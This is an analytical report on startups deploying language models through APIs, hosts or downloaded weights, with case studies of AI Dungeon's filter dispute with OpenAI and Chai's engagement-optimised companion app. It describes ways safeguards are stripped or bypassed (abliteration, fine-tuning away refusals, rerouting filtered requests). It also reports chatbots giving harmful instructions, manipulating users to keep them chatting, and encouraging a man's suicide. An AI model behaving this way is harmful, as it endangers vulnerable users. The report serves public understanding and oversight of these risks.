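# How Startups Deploy Unaligned Language Models Through Rented APIs and Downloaded Weights

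## What a startup rents, what it downloads, and which safeguards come with each

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training one of the best costs far more than most startups can raise, so they usually build on someone else's model. Some suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their strongest models on their own computers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send text and get text back. These models are called closed. Other suppliers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

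A base model has learned only to predict text and has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Suppliers usually add safety training, which makes the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. They also put external safeguards around the model, such as filters, account checks, usage logs and age limits. In this report, an unaligned model is one that never had safety training, has lost it, or learned to pursue an aim that conflicts with its users' interests. A startup can sell a product built on such a model, or sell a well-behaved model without the external safeguards used in the developer's own products.

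### Four routes to a model

The table lists four ways a startup can get its model, from least to most control. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

| Route | Where the model runs | What the startup can change |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a supplier's API | The supplier's computers | Its own app and the instructions it sends with each request |
| Fine-tuning through the supplier's API | The supplier's computers | The same, and the model's behaviour, through training examples |
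| Renting from a model host, a company that runs open-weight models for customers | The host's computers | The choice of model and of host, and often the model itself |
| Running downloaded weights | Computers under the startup's control | Everything |

Suppose a user of the startup's chatbot asks it to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If the startup calls a supplier's API, both companies can try to stop this. The startup may run its own filter before passing the text on, and the supplier can check the text with a classifier, a program that flags harmful content. The model will probably refuse because of its safety training, and if it doesn't, a second classifier can catch the answer. If all of this fails, the supplier still has its logs and a usage policy that the startup accepted. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*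 (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes this mixture of training, classifiers, customer checks, monitoring and policy enforcement as the usual practice for advanced closed models.

As a last resort, the supplier can suspend the startup's account, but this shuts out all of the startup's users. The supplier may know nothing about the person who typed the request, and only the startup can bar that person alone.

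A laboratory deals directly with the users of its own consumer app. In ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI can apply an age limit, offer parental controls, point someone in distress to a crisis line, or close the account of a person who keeps asking for ransomware. These protections are part of the app, so a startup that rents a model from OpenAI must build its own versions or go without. Its customers may not realise that the product lacks protections they know from ChatGPT.

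Fine-tuning through the supplier's API changes the model while leaving it on the supplier's computers. By January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered this service or had announced it, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). The ransomware request still goes through the supplier's classifiers and is still logged, but the model is less likely to refuse it, because further training tends to weaken safety training even when the examples are harmless. The brief concludes that fine-tuning access brings a closed model much closer to an open-weight one in risk. That is true of the model's own refusals but less so of the other safeguards, since the supplier can still read the traffic, block it and switch the model off.

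When a startup uses a model host, the company that trained the model sees neither the requests nor the answers. The host sees both, may or may not run a filter, and can close the startup's account under its terms of service. But losing one host may not disrupt the startup much. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models through a single API. The number of providers on it rose from 78 to 131 in a year, and several of them often compete to serve the same model.

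A startup that runs the weights itself has only the model's safety training and whatever safeguards it chooses to install. Suppliers sometimes publish filters alongside their weights, but as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who holds the model can trivially turn them off. The safety training is also easy to undo. The licence may forbid using the model to write ransomware, but no outside company can readily notice a breach, and there is no account to suspend.

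Mistakes are also harder to correct in downloaded models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to recall copies people have already downloaded.

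### Four ways a model comes to be unaligned

Some models never had safety training. Others had it but lost its effects by accident when a company fine-tuned them for a harmless purpose and did not check what else had changed. In other cases, people deliberately removed the safeguards through fine-tuning or through abliteration, an edit to the weights that suppresses refusals. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer may also train a model for another aim, such as keeping users talking for as long as possible.

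These cases need different remedies. A startup that removed its model's refusals by accident would probably want to know, and could find out with a routine test before launch. That test wouldn't help with a company that advertises the lack of refusals. It would also miss some harms, since a model trained to hold people's attention might refuse to write ransomware every time and still harm a lonely user.

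Mistral 7B is an early example of a model released without safety training. Mistral, a French startup, published it in September 2023 by posting a magnet link on Twitter, which let people download the model from one another's computers, with no central site that could take it down. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reports that the model discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and gave instructions for suicide, for killing one's wife and for making crack cocaine. The article drew on the outlet's own tests and on 178 questions and answers from Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher.

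Röttger's main complaint was that safety "was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms", as he told the outlet, although Mistral presented the model as an alternative to Meta's Llama 2, for which safety had been a central design aim. If Mistral had meant to share an unmoderated model, Röttger thought, it should have said so at the start. After Röttger published the answers, Mistral added a note to its release page describing Mistral 7B Instruct, the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, as a quick demonstration without "any moderation mechanism". A company can thus teach a model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse, which makes it more useful than a base model for any purpose, good or bad.

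The model did refuse some requests. It gave 404 Media seven steps in answer to a question about attacking a woman in the street, but when asked about beating one's wife, it refused and suggested a therapist. Asked why universities should not admit Jewish people, it argued against the premise. Presumably it had picked up scattered refusals and ordinary moral views from its training text. A quick check by a startup is therefore unreliable, because a developer who tries two or three obviously bad questions might see only refusals and conclude that somebody had done the safety work.

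Mistral argued that open models are a safeguard because public institutions and private companies can audit them for flaws and learn to detect their misuse. This is partly right, since outsiders cannot examine weights they do not have. But Röttger was asking for a safety evaluation or an honest label, and Mistral could have provided either while keeping the weights public.

### Why a startup might choose each route

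Most reasons for choosing to rent or download a model are unrelated to escaping safeguards. Renting through an API spares a startup the considerable work of running a model. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open source, surveyed some 1,400 developers about the obstacles to using open models. In its report, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% the difficulty of deployment. Closed models also tend to come with the security certifications and health-privacy terms that business customers ask for. Fine-tuning through the API lets a startup fit the model to a narrow task without buying hardware.

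One reason to choose open weights is price. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. The difference was smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $15.17, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12.

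AISI also lists privacy as a benefit, since a company can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the supplier. A clinic's or law firm's software might need this. A startup that rents the model from a host loses some of this privacy, because the host receives the text. Downloaded weights also give a startup independence, because the supplier can't change or retire them as it can a closed model that the startup's product depends on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

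Refusals of harmless requests are another reason, and the hardest to judge from outside. 404 Media's examples from 2023 were ChatGPT refusing to engage in harmless sexting and Microsoft's Bing refusing to draw Julius Caesar. The problem is more serious in security work, because a defender studying an attack may have to make the same requests as the attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic in the same article thought this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

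### How far open-weight models trail

A startup that chooses open weights gets a somewhat older level of ability, and how much older depends on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that scores models from different years on one scale, and measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best model in existence is probably longer.

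Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. That lag equalled eight points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Narrower tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October 2026, Barry calculated a cybersecurity lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. AISI measured lags of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025.

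The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether developers can see the test beforehand. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One likely explanation is that some open-weight developers train towards the public tests. This fits an observation in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust in use than open ones with similar scores.

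So three or four months is a low estimate of how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones, and on unfamiliar problems the lag may be more than twice that. The lag hardly matters for many products. A chat companion or a customer-service assistant doesn't need this autumn's best model, since last spring's was already very capable. The lag also limits how long any safeguard around a closed model can keep its abilities out of general reach.

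### Who uses open-weight models, and for what

The fullest usage figures come from OpenRouter, which has a commercial interest in them because it sells access to the models it counts. Employees of OpenRouter and of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenRouter, together wrote the first large study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). *State of AI* covers more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens on the platform.

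About 52% of the open-weight tokens went to roleplay, and 15 to 20% to programming. But among Chinese open-weight models, around 33% went to roleplay and 39% to programming and technology together. Closed models' share of all roleplay fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the autumn.

Open models may attract roleplay because they are "often less constrained by content filters", as Aubakirova and colleagues suggest, but their data could not establish this. They had no access to the conversations. An automatic classifier sorted a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each, from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The roleplay category also combines fantasy games, adult content and other creative dialogue. A price difference could explain some of the pattern too.

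In the week of November 23, 2026, open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 31% in the first week of December 2025. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. The payments company Stripe, which had acquired OpenRouter in November, published the new report, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026).

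Most of this growth came from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. Customer accounts whose activity looked like an agent's accounted for 79% of all tokens in November but only 21% of requests. An agent rereads its files and earlier steps at each call, so its requests averaged 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. The 78% is therefore a poor measure of how many people talk to an open-weight model or how many products contain one. The 2025 figure for roleplay's share of tokens also looks out of date, though as many people as before, or more, may use these models for companionship.

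Other sources agree on the direction. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026 on a similar service run by Vercel, a web hosting company. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Developers took open models into production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than weak models.

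None of the platform figures include startups that run downloaded weights on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that companies most often run small models this way, so use of small models may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell. Nobody has a comparable count of use on startups' own machines, where the startup alone decides which external safeguards exist.

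## AI Dungeon: a game company and OpenAI's content rules, 2020 to 2021

AI Dungeon is a text game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next, for as long as the player likes. Nick Walton wrote the first version at a college hackathon. The version he released in December 2019 ran on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with public weights, and he gave the code away. About 100,000 people played it in the first week, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). Walton and his brother Alan then founded Latitude, a Utah company, to develop the game.

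In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger closed model that OpenAI rented out through its first API. GPT-3 was a base model, so any protection had to come from outside the weights.

### Approval without filters

At first OpenAI gave only selected customers access to the API, and it reviewed each app before launch. Reviewers asked how risky and how open-ended the app was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to handle misuse. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) said that apps that generate large amounts of text from any prompt were especially easy to misuse. Filters, active monitoring and limits on topic or length could make them safer. The company also said it was renting GPT-3 out rather than publishing it partly so that it could control misuse.

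OpenAI approved AI Dungeon even though the app was very open-ended, and used it in marketing as an example of what GPT-3 could do. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI exempted Latitude, the game's developer, from the filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content that most customers had to use.

People had begun to use the game as a back door to GPT-3, which few could then access directly, and Latitude guarded against this misuse. Walton, writing on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), explained that when a player supplied a custom opening, the older GPT-2 wrote the first passage after it. Latitude also stopped the model from using certain tokens, partly for safety.

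The company also fine-tuned GPT-3. In *Dragon Model Upgrade*, Walton announced the new version and described several weeks of work with OpenAI, including training on the game's own data, which he elsewhere described as text adventures. The training adapted a general text predictor to the game, and paying players got the result under the name Dragon.

Sexual content had been a problem since the GPT-2 version. The model sometimes introduced it unasked, for example when a player mounted a dragon to travel. Players also noticed in the early months that the model would write children into sexual scenes. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* dates the game's content problems to the arrival of GPT-3, but Wired traces them to the first days after launch. Latitude added an optional safe mode, which removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that safe mode improved the erotic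 writing, because the model used euphemisms instead.

Many players wanted the adult material. In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that Latitude would rather help people avoid content they disliked than police their stories.

### April 2021: a filter in a hurry

That position lasted about two months. OpenAI told Wired that in April a new monitoring system had revealed players generating stories about sex with children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude later wrote, in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, that it had noticed such stories among those players had published and then approached OpenAI. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI could see requests to its model and Latitude could see its own public library.

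According to Latitude, OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such stories, but Utah Business describes the stories as a breach of existing terms. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has no entry between March 12 and August 4, 2021, so the change may have been a new condition for Latitude rather than a new public rule. Latitude agreed with the prohibition.

The disagreement was over how to enforce it. OpenAI was then Latitude's only supplier of language models, and Latitude believed it might lose access altogether unless it adopted OpenAI's filters or built its own in a very short time. Latitude built its own filter. OpenAI's filters would also have blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence of an ordinary adventure.

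Latitude switched the filter on as a test on April 26 without telling players. Some of them found their stories interrupted by the message "The AI doesn't know what to say". The filter caught a lot of harmless text, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. It also flagged accounts and banned some automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some of the bans were mistakes.

The next day the company explained the test in a blog post. Players learned that staff might read flagged stories, including private ones. Latitude later said that OpenAI had required it to do this. Many players accepted a ban on sexual content about children but objected to strangers reading their private fiction, and some expected the list of forbidden subjects to grow. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within three weeks.

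Two leaks made the fear of exposure more reasonable. One player found a security flaw that left every story open to outsiders, and downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April. The player checked a sample of 188,000 and found that 31% contained words suggesting explicit sex. This word count is a crude measure and doesn't show how many stories involved children, but it suggests that OpenAI's standard filter would have interfered with much of what people did in the game.

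On May 27, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content about children. OpenAI's monitoring, which had caught the abuse, had also exposed players' private writing to strangers. Latitude says OpenAI shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. It also says it was slow to tell players, partly on its lawyers' advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve its public statements.

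### Who wrote the forbidden text

OpenAI said that players typed words that caused the game to produce these stories. Some players did, but others examined Latitude's fine-tuning data and found unsafe material in it. Latitude admitted that it should have screened the data better. It removed the material and trained a new model, but the new model still produced unsafe content. On further review, Latitude concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe data. Some players had lost their accounts over passages they did not write.

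This could happen because the model's writing became part of the story. A model whose training text includes stories that sexualise children can turn an innocent scene in the same direction. Walton had explained that each request contained roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the adventure, which would include the model's own earlier writing. A filter that reads all of this cannot tell from the words alone who wrote them. A player could delete an unwanted passage, but one who played on would send it with the next request.

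Latitude and OpenAI were therefore also at fault, along with the players. Latitude chose the fine-tuning data and banned people by algorithm. OpenAI supplied the base model, approved an app of the kind it considered easiest to misuse, and exempted the app from the usual filters. The blame is harder to divide between them because Latitude gives no count of the wrongful bans. The claim about the base model also comes from Latitude, which had an interest in sharing the blame. The claim is plausible, though, because OpenAI had trained the model on billions of words from the web.

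The retraining is the most useful evidence. Latitude cleaned the data it controlled, but that was not enough. It could not clean the rest, so it relied on filters to catch unwanted text the model had already learned to produce.

### Leaving OpenAI

In August 2021 Latitude stopped having staff read private stories and announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI's filter had been blocking players whenever their text triggered it. Under the new arrangement, Latitude's own models would answer those requests instead. Techdirt reports that players got slower responses but fewer interruptions. Latitude's content policy still applied, including the ban on sexual material about children.

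Sending flagged text to another model kept it away from OpenAI's model, but the player could still get an answer. A filter on a rented model controls only what that model does, so a customer with a second model can send rejected requests there.

By the end of the year Latitude had switched to AI21 Labs as its main supplier. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) attributes the change to cost and to OpenAI's restrictions on violence, which got in the way of swords and fights. This is a supplier's marketing, but other accounts support both reasons. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay on games of this kind, also names GPT-3's cost and OpenAI's compulsory moderation as Latitude's problems that spring. According to Newsio, Walton estimated that the company spent nearly $200,000 a month on OpenAI's models and Amazon's computers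 at the peak in 2021, and he described the replacement as cheaper. The content rules alone may have been enough to make Latitude leave, but it is impossible to tell from this case because the company also had a financial reason to switch.

Latitude started with AI21 Labs' biggest model, which had 178 billion weights, then found that one with 17 billion, far fewer than GPT-3, was good enough for the game. It cost less and responded faster, and AI21 rated the smaller model's output above that of GPT-J, a small open-weight model.

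Some players left sooner. A new company, NovelAI, promised a similar game based on GPT-Neo, an open-weight model that OpenAI did not control. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's chat server gained more than 6,000 members within days of Latitude's announcement, before the game had reached its first test version. Joining a chat server is easier than changing games, so this is better evidence of anger than of lost customers. But players now had an alternative, and those with a suitable computer could run GPT-Neo themselves, with no company to read their stories or close their accounts. Latitude eventually trained its own story model and published the weights for anyone to run at home, as AI Dungeon's *Wayfarer 12B* explains.

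OpenAI therefore had power over Latitude only briefly. In April 2021 it could get Latitude to build a filter in a hurry, because Latitude had no other supplier and feared for its business. By December Latitude had found another supplier, and OpenAI could no longer enforce its rules on the game's main model or see how players used it.

Latitude kept its ban on sexual content about children after it left OpenAI. It later introduced three safety settings, called Safe, Moderate and Mature, and hired an outside firm, Hive, to score content automatically without storing it. But OpenAI could no longer decide which rules applied, and a less scrupulous company could have dropped the ban.

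### OpenAI's access rules since then

Reviewing every app became harder as the business grew. Nine months after the API's launch, OpenAI counted more than 300 apps and tens of thousands of developers. In October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for a decision, and in November it stopped asking them to register their apps. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, published in March 2023, attributes the end of pre-launch review to better automated monitoring.

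Under the policy in force since November 20, 2026, a company needs OpenAI's approval to give other people direct access to the models, as a marketplace does, but not to build a model into an app. A game like AI Dungeon could therefore now launch without review. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers move up usage tiers automatically as they buy more credit. National security work still requires approval, as do OpenAI's specialised models for cybersecurity and biology. For certain other models and features, a customer may have to show a government identity card or business documents, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. A customer that fails this check keeps its existing access.

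Most of the control now comes after launch. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that a classifier sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model. A startup can also send, with each request, a code that identifies the user without giving a name. OpenAI can then block that one person, which otherwise only the startup could do. It currently uses these blocks for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and it cannot reverse them.

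OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the codes, along with user logins, testing and a free moderation tool, but a startup can launch without any of them.

Latitude's case gives only weak support for bringing back OpenAI's old reviews. OpenAI's reviewers had the right questions in 2020 and still approved an unfiltered game. Monitoring eventually found the abuse, after the game had run on GPT-3 for about nine months. A reviewer who insisted on OpenAI's own list of precautions could have reduced the harm during those months, before anyone had built the monitoring.

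The content rules have also changed. In late 2021 OpenAI prohibited projects that knowingly generated sexually explicit or violent content, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. The 2026 policy has no general ban on sexual or violent fiction for adults, but it forbids sexualising anyone under 18, and OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such cases. A company running an adventure game for adults would probably find these rules easier to follow than Latitude found the earlier ones.

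A new startup could not adapt OpenAI's model as Latitude did, because in May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to customers who had never used it. Existing customers can start new training only until January 6, 2027, according to a company email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. To train a model on its own stories, a new startup will have to use another supplier or download a model's weights.

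## Chai: a companion app built on a downloaded model

A startup that downloads a model's weights needs no supplier's approval to launch, and the supplier cannot see what happens in the app. Chai Research built its companion app this way. William Beauchamp, a former quantitative trader, founded the company in Cambridge, England, and moved it to Palo Alto in 2022. The app offers invented characters that people chat with for friendship, romance or fun. In 2023 the characters included "your goth friend" and "possessive girlfriend", according to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), and users could also create their own.

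Chai's characters ran on a version of GPT-J, an open-weight model. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released GPT-J in 2021 as an alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. It has 6 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so a small company could afford to run it. GPT-J is a base model, and EleutherAI gave it no safety training.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023), Chai's own paper, describes how the company adapted GPT-J. Chai first fine-tuned the model on novels and other literature. The team had found that training on ordinary conversations made the chatbot bland, while fiction made it more captivating. People in novels are often jealous, desperate or in love, so this probably also made the chatbot's characters more dramatic.

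### Scoring replies by whether people keep talking

Large laboratories commonly pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers those people judged more helpful, honest and harmless. Chai used the same technique but replaced the paid judgments with its customers' behaviour. This was cheaper, and it changed the aim to engagement and entertainment, which Irvine and colleagues considered the critical qualities to optimise in a social chatbot.

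They collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each reply, they knew how many more messages the user sent, whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply, and sometimes how many stars the user gave it. They used these records to label replies automatically. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least two more messages and did not ask for a different reply.

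A second, much smaller model then learned to predict the label. Given a reply *r* and the recent conversation, it estimates

R(*r*) = the probability that *r* is engaging, given the conversation so far.

Each time a user wrote, the chatbot produced several candidate replies, usually four. The scoring model rated each one, and the app sent the reply with the highest R.

Suppose a user writes that work was awful and that it is time for bed. The replies and scores below are invented.

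| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "Sleep well. Tomorrow may be easier." | 0.35 |
| "What happened at work?" | 0.64 |
| "Please stay. I was so lonely without you today." | 0.71 |
| "Work is a place where people work." | 0.12 |

The app sends the third reply. The first may be the best one for a tired person, but it tends to end the conversation, so it gets a low score from a model trained only to predict whether the user will write back.

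Choosing among replies in this way can change a chatbot's character without changing its weights. If one in ten generated replies pleads with the user to stay, and such replies always score highest, the app will send one whenever any of the four candidates does so. This happens about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 57% with eight candidates.

Researchers at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that bots on five of six companion apps, including Chai, answered goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages. Such messages could result from scoring for engagement or from a character that somebody wrote to be clingy.

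### How well it worked

Chai measured the effect with A/B tests, randomly assigning users to either the chatbot alone or the same chatbot with the scoring model. It usually tracked conversation length for twelve hours. When a scoring model beat the previous best, the company ran a longer test on new users, at least 10,000 per group, and recorded who was still using the app over the next thirty days.

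One thirty-day test compared three scoring models that each predicted something different about the user. The changes are relative to the chatbot without scoring.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

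Irvine and colleagues don't give the real starting figure, but if 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to 13. Random assignment makes it fairly safe to credit the scoring model with the difference. The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 percentage points.

The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. This is somewhat in Chai's favour, since it suggests that people returned partly because they liked the replies, not only because the bot prolonged chats. Star ratings, the most direct evidence of what people liked, were less useful. A scoring model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. Since 84% of all ratings were four stars, they contained little information to learn from.

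Adding training data improved the scoring model more than making it bigger. Ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many weights added 5. The scoring model also worked about equally well when the team attached it to Pygmalion, another group's fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Chai's records of what kept its users talking were therefore harder to replace than its downloaded model.

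The tests give little information about the heaviest users. On October 25, 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2%, or over 6,000, had more than 500. A few very long conversations made the average unstable, so the team counted only those with up to 100 messages. This is a reasonable way to steady the average, but it leaves out the people most likely to have become dependent on a character. The paper also includes no measure of harmful replies or of users' wellbeing. Parts of it are unfinished, with "X%" where some results should be.

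Someone who returns to the app every night out of loneliness or dependence produces the same labels as someone who returns for fun, so the scoring model learns to encourage both. Chai could reply that engagement is a fair measure for entertainment, since novelists and game designers also want people to keep going, and most people who come back to an app probably enjoy it. Encouraging engagement does match the user's interests most of the time, but it conflicts with them when the user would be better off stopping, sleeping or talking to a doctor. That makes the scoring model misaligned in the sense used here, even if nobody at Chai wished anyone harm.

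### A death in Belgium

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on Chai. He was a health researcher with a wife and two young children. His widow shared the chat logs with the newspaper, which withheld his name.

He had become extremely anxious about climate change and withdrawn from his family and friends. His widow said that he no longer saw any human solution and placed all his hopes in technology. The chatbot, Eliza, became his confidante. According to the logs La Libre reviewed, as reported in Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023), the bot fed his worries, led him to believe that his children were dead, and wrote that he loved it more than his wife. He offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save the planet. The bot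 did not talk him out of it, and encouraged him to join Eliza.

His widow believes that he would still be alive without these conversations. She may be right, but nobody can establish this. The man had a history of psychological difficulties, according to De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023). His widow said his state before he met Eliza was worrying, but not so bad that he would have taken his life. The conversations may have made him worse, or he may have talked to the bot more because he was already getting worse, and both could be true. The public has seen only extracts from the logs, but they show that he told the bot he was thinking of dying and that it encouraged him. That was a grave failure of the product, whatever else contributed to his death.

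It is also uncertain whether the scoring model chose the replies he read. According to a timeline on the company's website, it deployed the system that picks the best of four replies in March 2023, the month the death became public. Some users had it earlier through the A/B tests. The man may have been one of them, or he may have talked only to the fine-tuned model.

Reporters easily reproduced the problem. De Standaard created a character on the app and wrote to it as a depressed person. The bot tried to cheer the user up a few times but soon began suggesting suicide. The app never offered a helpline. Chai had built an external filter for sexually explicit content, which users could switch off, but it had no external safeguard against suicide.

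The newspaper sent a screenshot to Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai, who answered that the company was a very small team and had never meant to harm anyone. A few days later he sent a picture of a new warning, which he said had been appearing since that Monday whenever someone mentioned suicide. The warning, quoted in The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust*, urged people with suicidal thoughts to seek help. Beauchamp told Vice that the team had worked around the clock on the feature once it heard of the death.

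The speed of the change suggests that Chai could have added a basic warning from the start. After the change, the app still gave dangerous information about suicide to Vice reporters who explicitly asked for it. Beauchamp described the feature as putting a helpful text underneath the conversation. It didn't change the model or how the app chose replies, so a person in crisis could see an offer of help and a harmful answer on the same screen.

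### Chai's optimisation and EleutherAI's weights

Rialan told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work. This statement is more credible because companies seldom volunteer to take blame away from a supplier. Chai's paper, from the same month, supports the statement with figures.

The statement explains the bot's jealousy and declarations of love better than it explains the encouragement of suicide. Training on fiction and optimising for engagement could well produce a possessive character, but a base model might go along with talk of suicide without either. It generates a likely continuation of a text, and if one character has agreed with another's despair for several pages, more agreement is likely. EleutherAI had not trained GPT-J to break off and urge the person to get help,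 and Chai's optimisation did not reward it for doing so.

One could test how much each company contributed by putting the original GPT-J and Chai's version through the same conversations with a simulated person in distress. Irvine and colleagues compared their chatbots only on engagement.

EleutherAI had none of the power over Chai that OpenAI had over AI Dungeon. It received no requests from Chai's users, had no account to suspend, and could not take the weights back. It could have influenced what happened only before or when it released the weights.

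Safety training at that point might have helped. A scoring model can only select from the replies it gets, so if all four candidates urge a suicidal person to find help, the most engaging of them is still fairly safe. But it is difficult to blame EleutherAI for leaving this out, because Chai's fine-tuning could have undone the training, and few developers in 2021 knew how to do it well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which popularized the method and which Chai's team used as a template, dates from 2022.

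Publishers of model weights have less excuse for neglecting safety today, because the methods are well known. The public can reasonably expect them to publish a safety evaluation, state plainly what training the model has not had, and do some safety training if they think companies will build consumer products on it. Several proposals would also make suppliers liable for some harms.

Chai bore most of the responsibility. The company decided to offer the model as a friend or lover, made engagement the goal, and could see the conversations. EleutherAI made neither decision and could not see the conversations. A publisher that knew a base model was going into companion apps and said nothing would be harder to defend.

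### Bigger models with the same aim

Chai soon began training the language model itself to keep users chatting. CHAI reports that in May 2023 it used reinforcement learning "to decrease the probability a chat session ends". An engineer can switch off a separate scoring model at any time, but a model trained this way produces replies that hold people's attention without one, and changing that means retraining or replacing the model. Chai also kept the scoring, and in December 2023 it doubled the number of candidate replies to eight.

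By then Chai was also mixing several models in one conversation, choosing at random which one wrote each reply. According to its paper *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a blend of three models, with 6 to 13 billion weights each, kept users better than ChatGPT, which the paper puts at 175 billion. Chai ran this test itself, on its own customers, but the result suggests that a companion app doesn't much need the strongest closed models, and so has little need to accept their suppliers' rules.

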